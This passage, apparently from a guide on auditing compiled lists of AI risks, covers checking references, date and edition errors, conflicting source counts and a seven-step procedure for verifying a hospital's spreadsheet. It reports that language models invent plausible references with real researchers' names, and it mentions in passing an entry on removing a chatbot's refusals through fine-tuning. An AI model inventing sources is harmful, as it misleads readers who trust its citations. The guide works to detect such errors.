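Language models can also invent references, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. Checking references against a database helps, but real works may be missing from it. Data Leverage References, a public bibliography, marks NIST's 2025 taxonomy as "Not found" after an automatic check, although the report is real. According to the bibliography, the database may not include new or non-academic work. Government reports and security lists are especially likely to fail such a check.

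Suppose a machine-made list has 200 references, 10 of them invented. If a checker marks all 10 as "not found", along with 5% of the 190 real ones, deleting everything it marked would remove about 10 real sources as well as the 10 invented ones. A person therefore needs to look for each marked document on its publisher's website.

Errors in a reference to a real document are harder to catch than invented references. The index entry for NIST's taxonomy has the wrong date and leaves out the authors, but it would pass a test for invented references because the document exists and the link works. Only a comparison with the title page would reveal the errors.

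The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells AI assistants to check its own pages before giving exact counts and to prefer them to copies, but those pages disagree on the number of source documents. The home page gives 65, while *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives 74. The current number is 74, since the additions in the version history also bring the total to 74. An assistant that relies on the home page would therefore give the wrong count.

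MIT's database links risks to quotations and page numbers in the original documents, a practice that would make machine-made lists easier to check. If a language model extracts an entry, whoever compiles the list can require a quotation and page number, then use an ordinary program to confirm that the quotation appears on that page. This would catch invented text, but a person would still have to decide whether the quotation supports the entry.

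### How to check a compiled list

The hospital could check each entry in its spreadsheet in seven steps.

1. **Source and edition.** Open the original document and copy the title, authors and edition from its title page. For an identifier, record the edition too, because OWASP's LLM06 has had three meanings.
2. **Definition.** Copy the original definition along with the name. If the source doesn't give one, mark the entry as undefined instead of guessing.
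3. **Kind of evidence.** Say whether the entry comes from an expert's opinion, a laboratory result, a demonstration on a realistic system or an attack on a real victim. Record failures without an attacker separately.
4. **Date.** Give the date of the evidence as well as the date of the list. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, for example, all of them from 2022 or 2023. A list copied from it today would look newer than it was.
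5. **Matching rule.** Write down what makes two entries the same before merging any, and keep the original names so that someone can undo the merger.
6. **Second reader.** Have another person classify the entries without seeing the first person's answers. For 23 entries, the second reader can do them all; for 1,725, a random sample is more realistic. If the two often disagree, the rule probably needs rewriting.
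7. **Record of exclusions.** Keep rejected entries in a separate table with the reason for each. If the hospital later lets customers fine-tune its chatbot, its staff can then find the entry on removing refusals and put it back.
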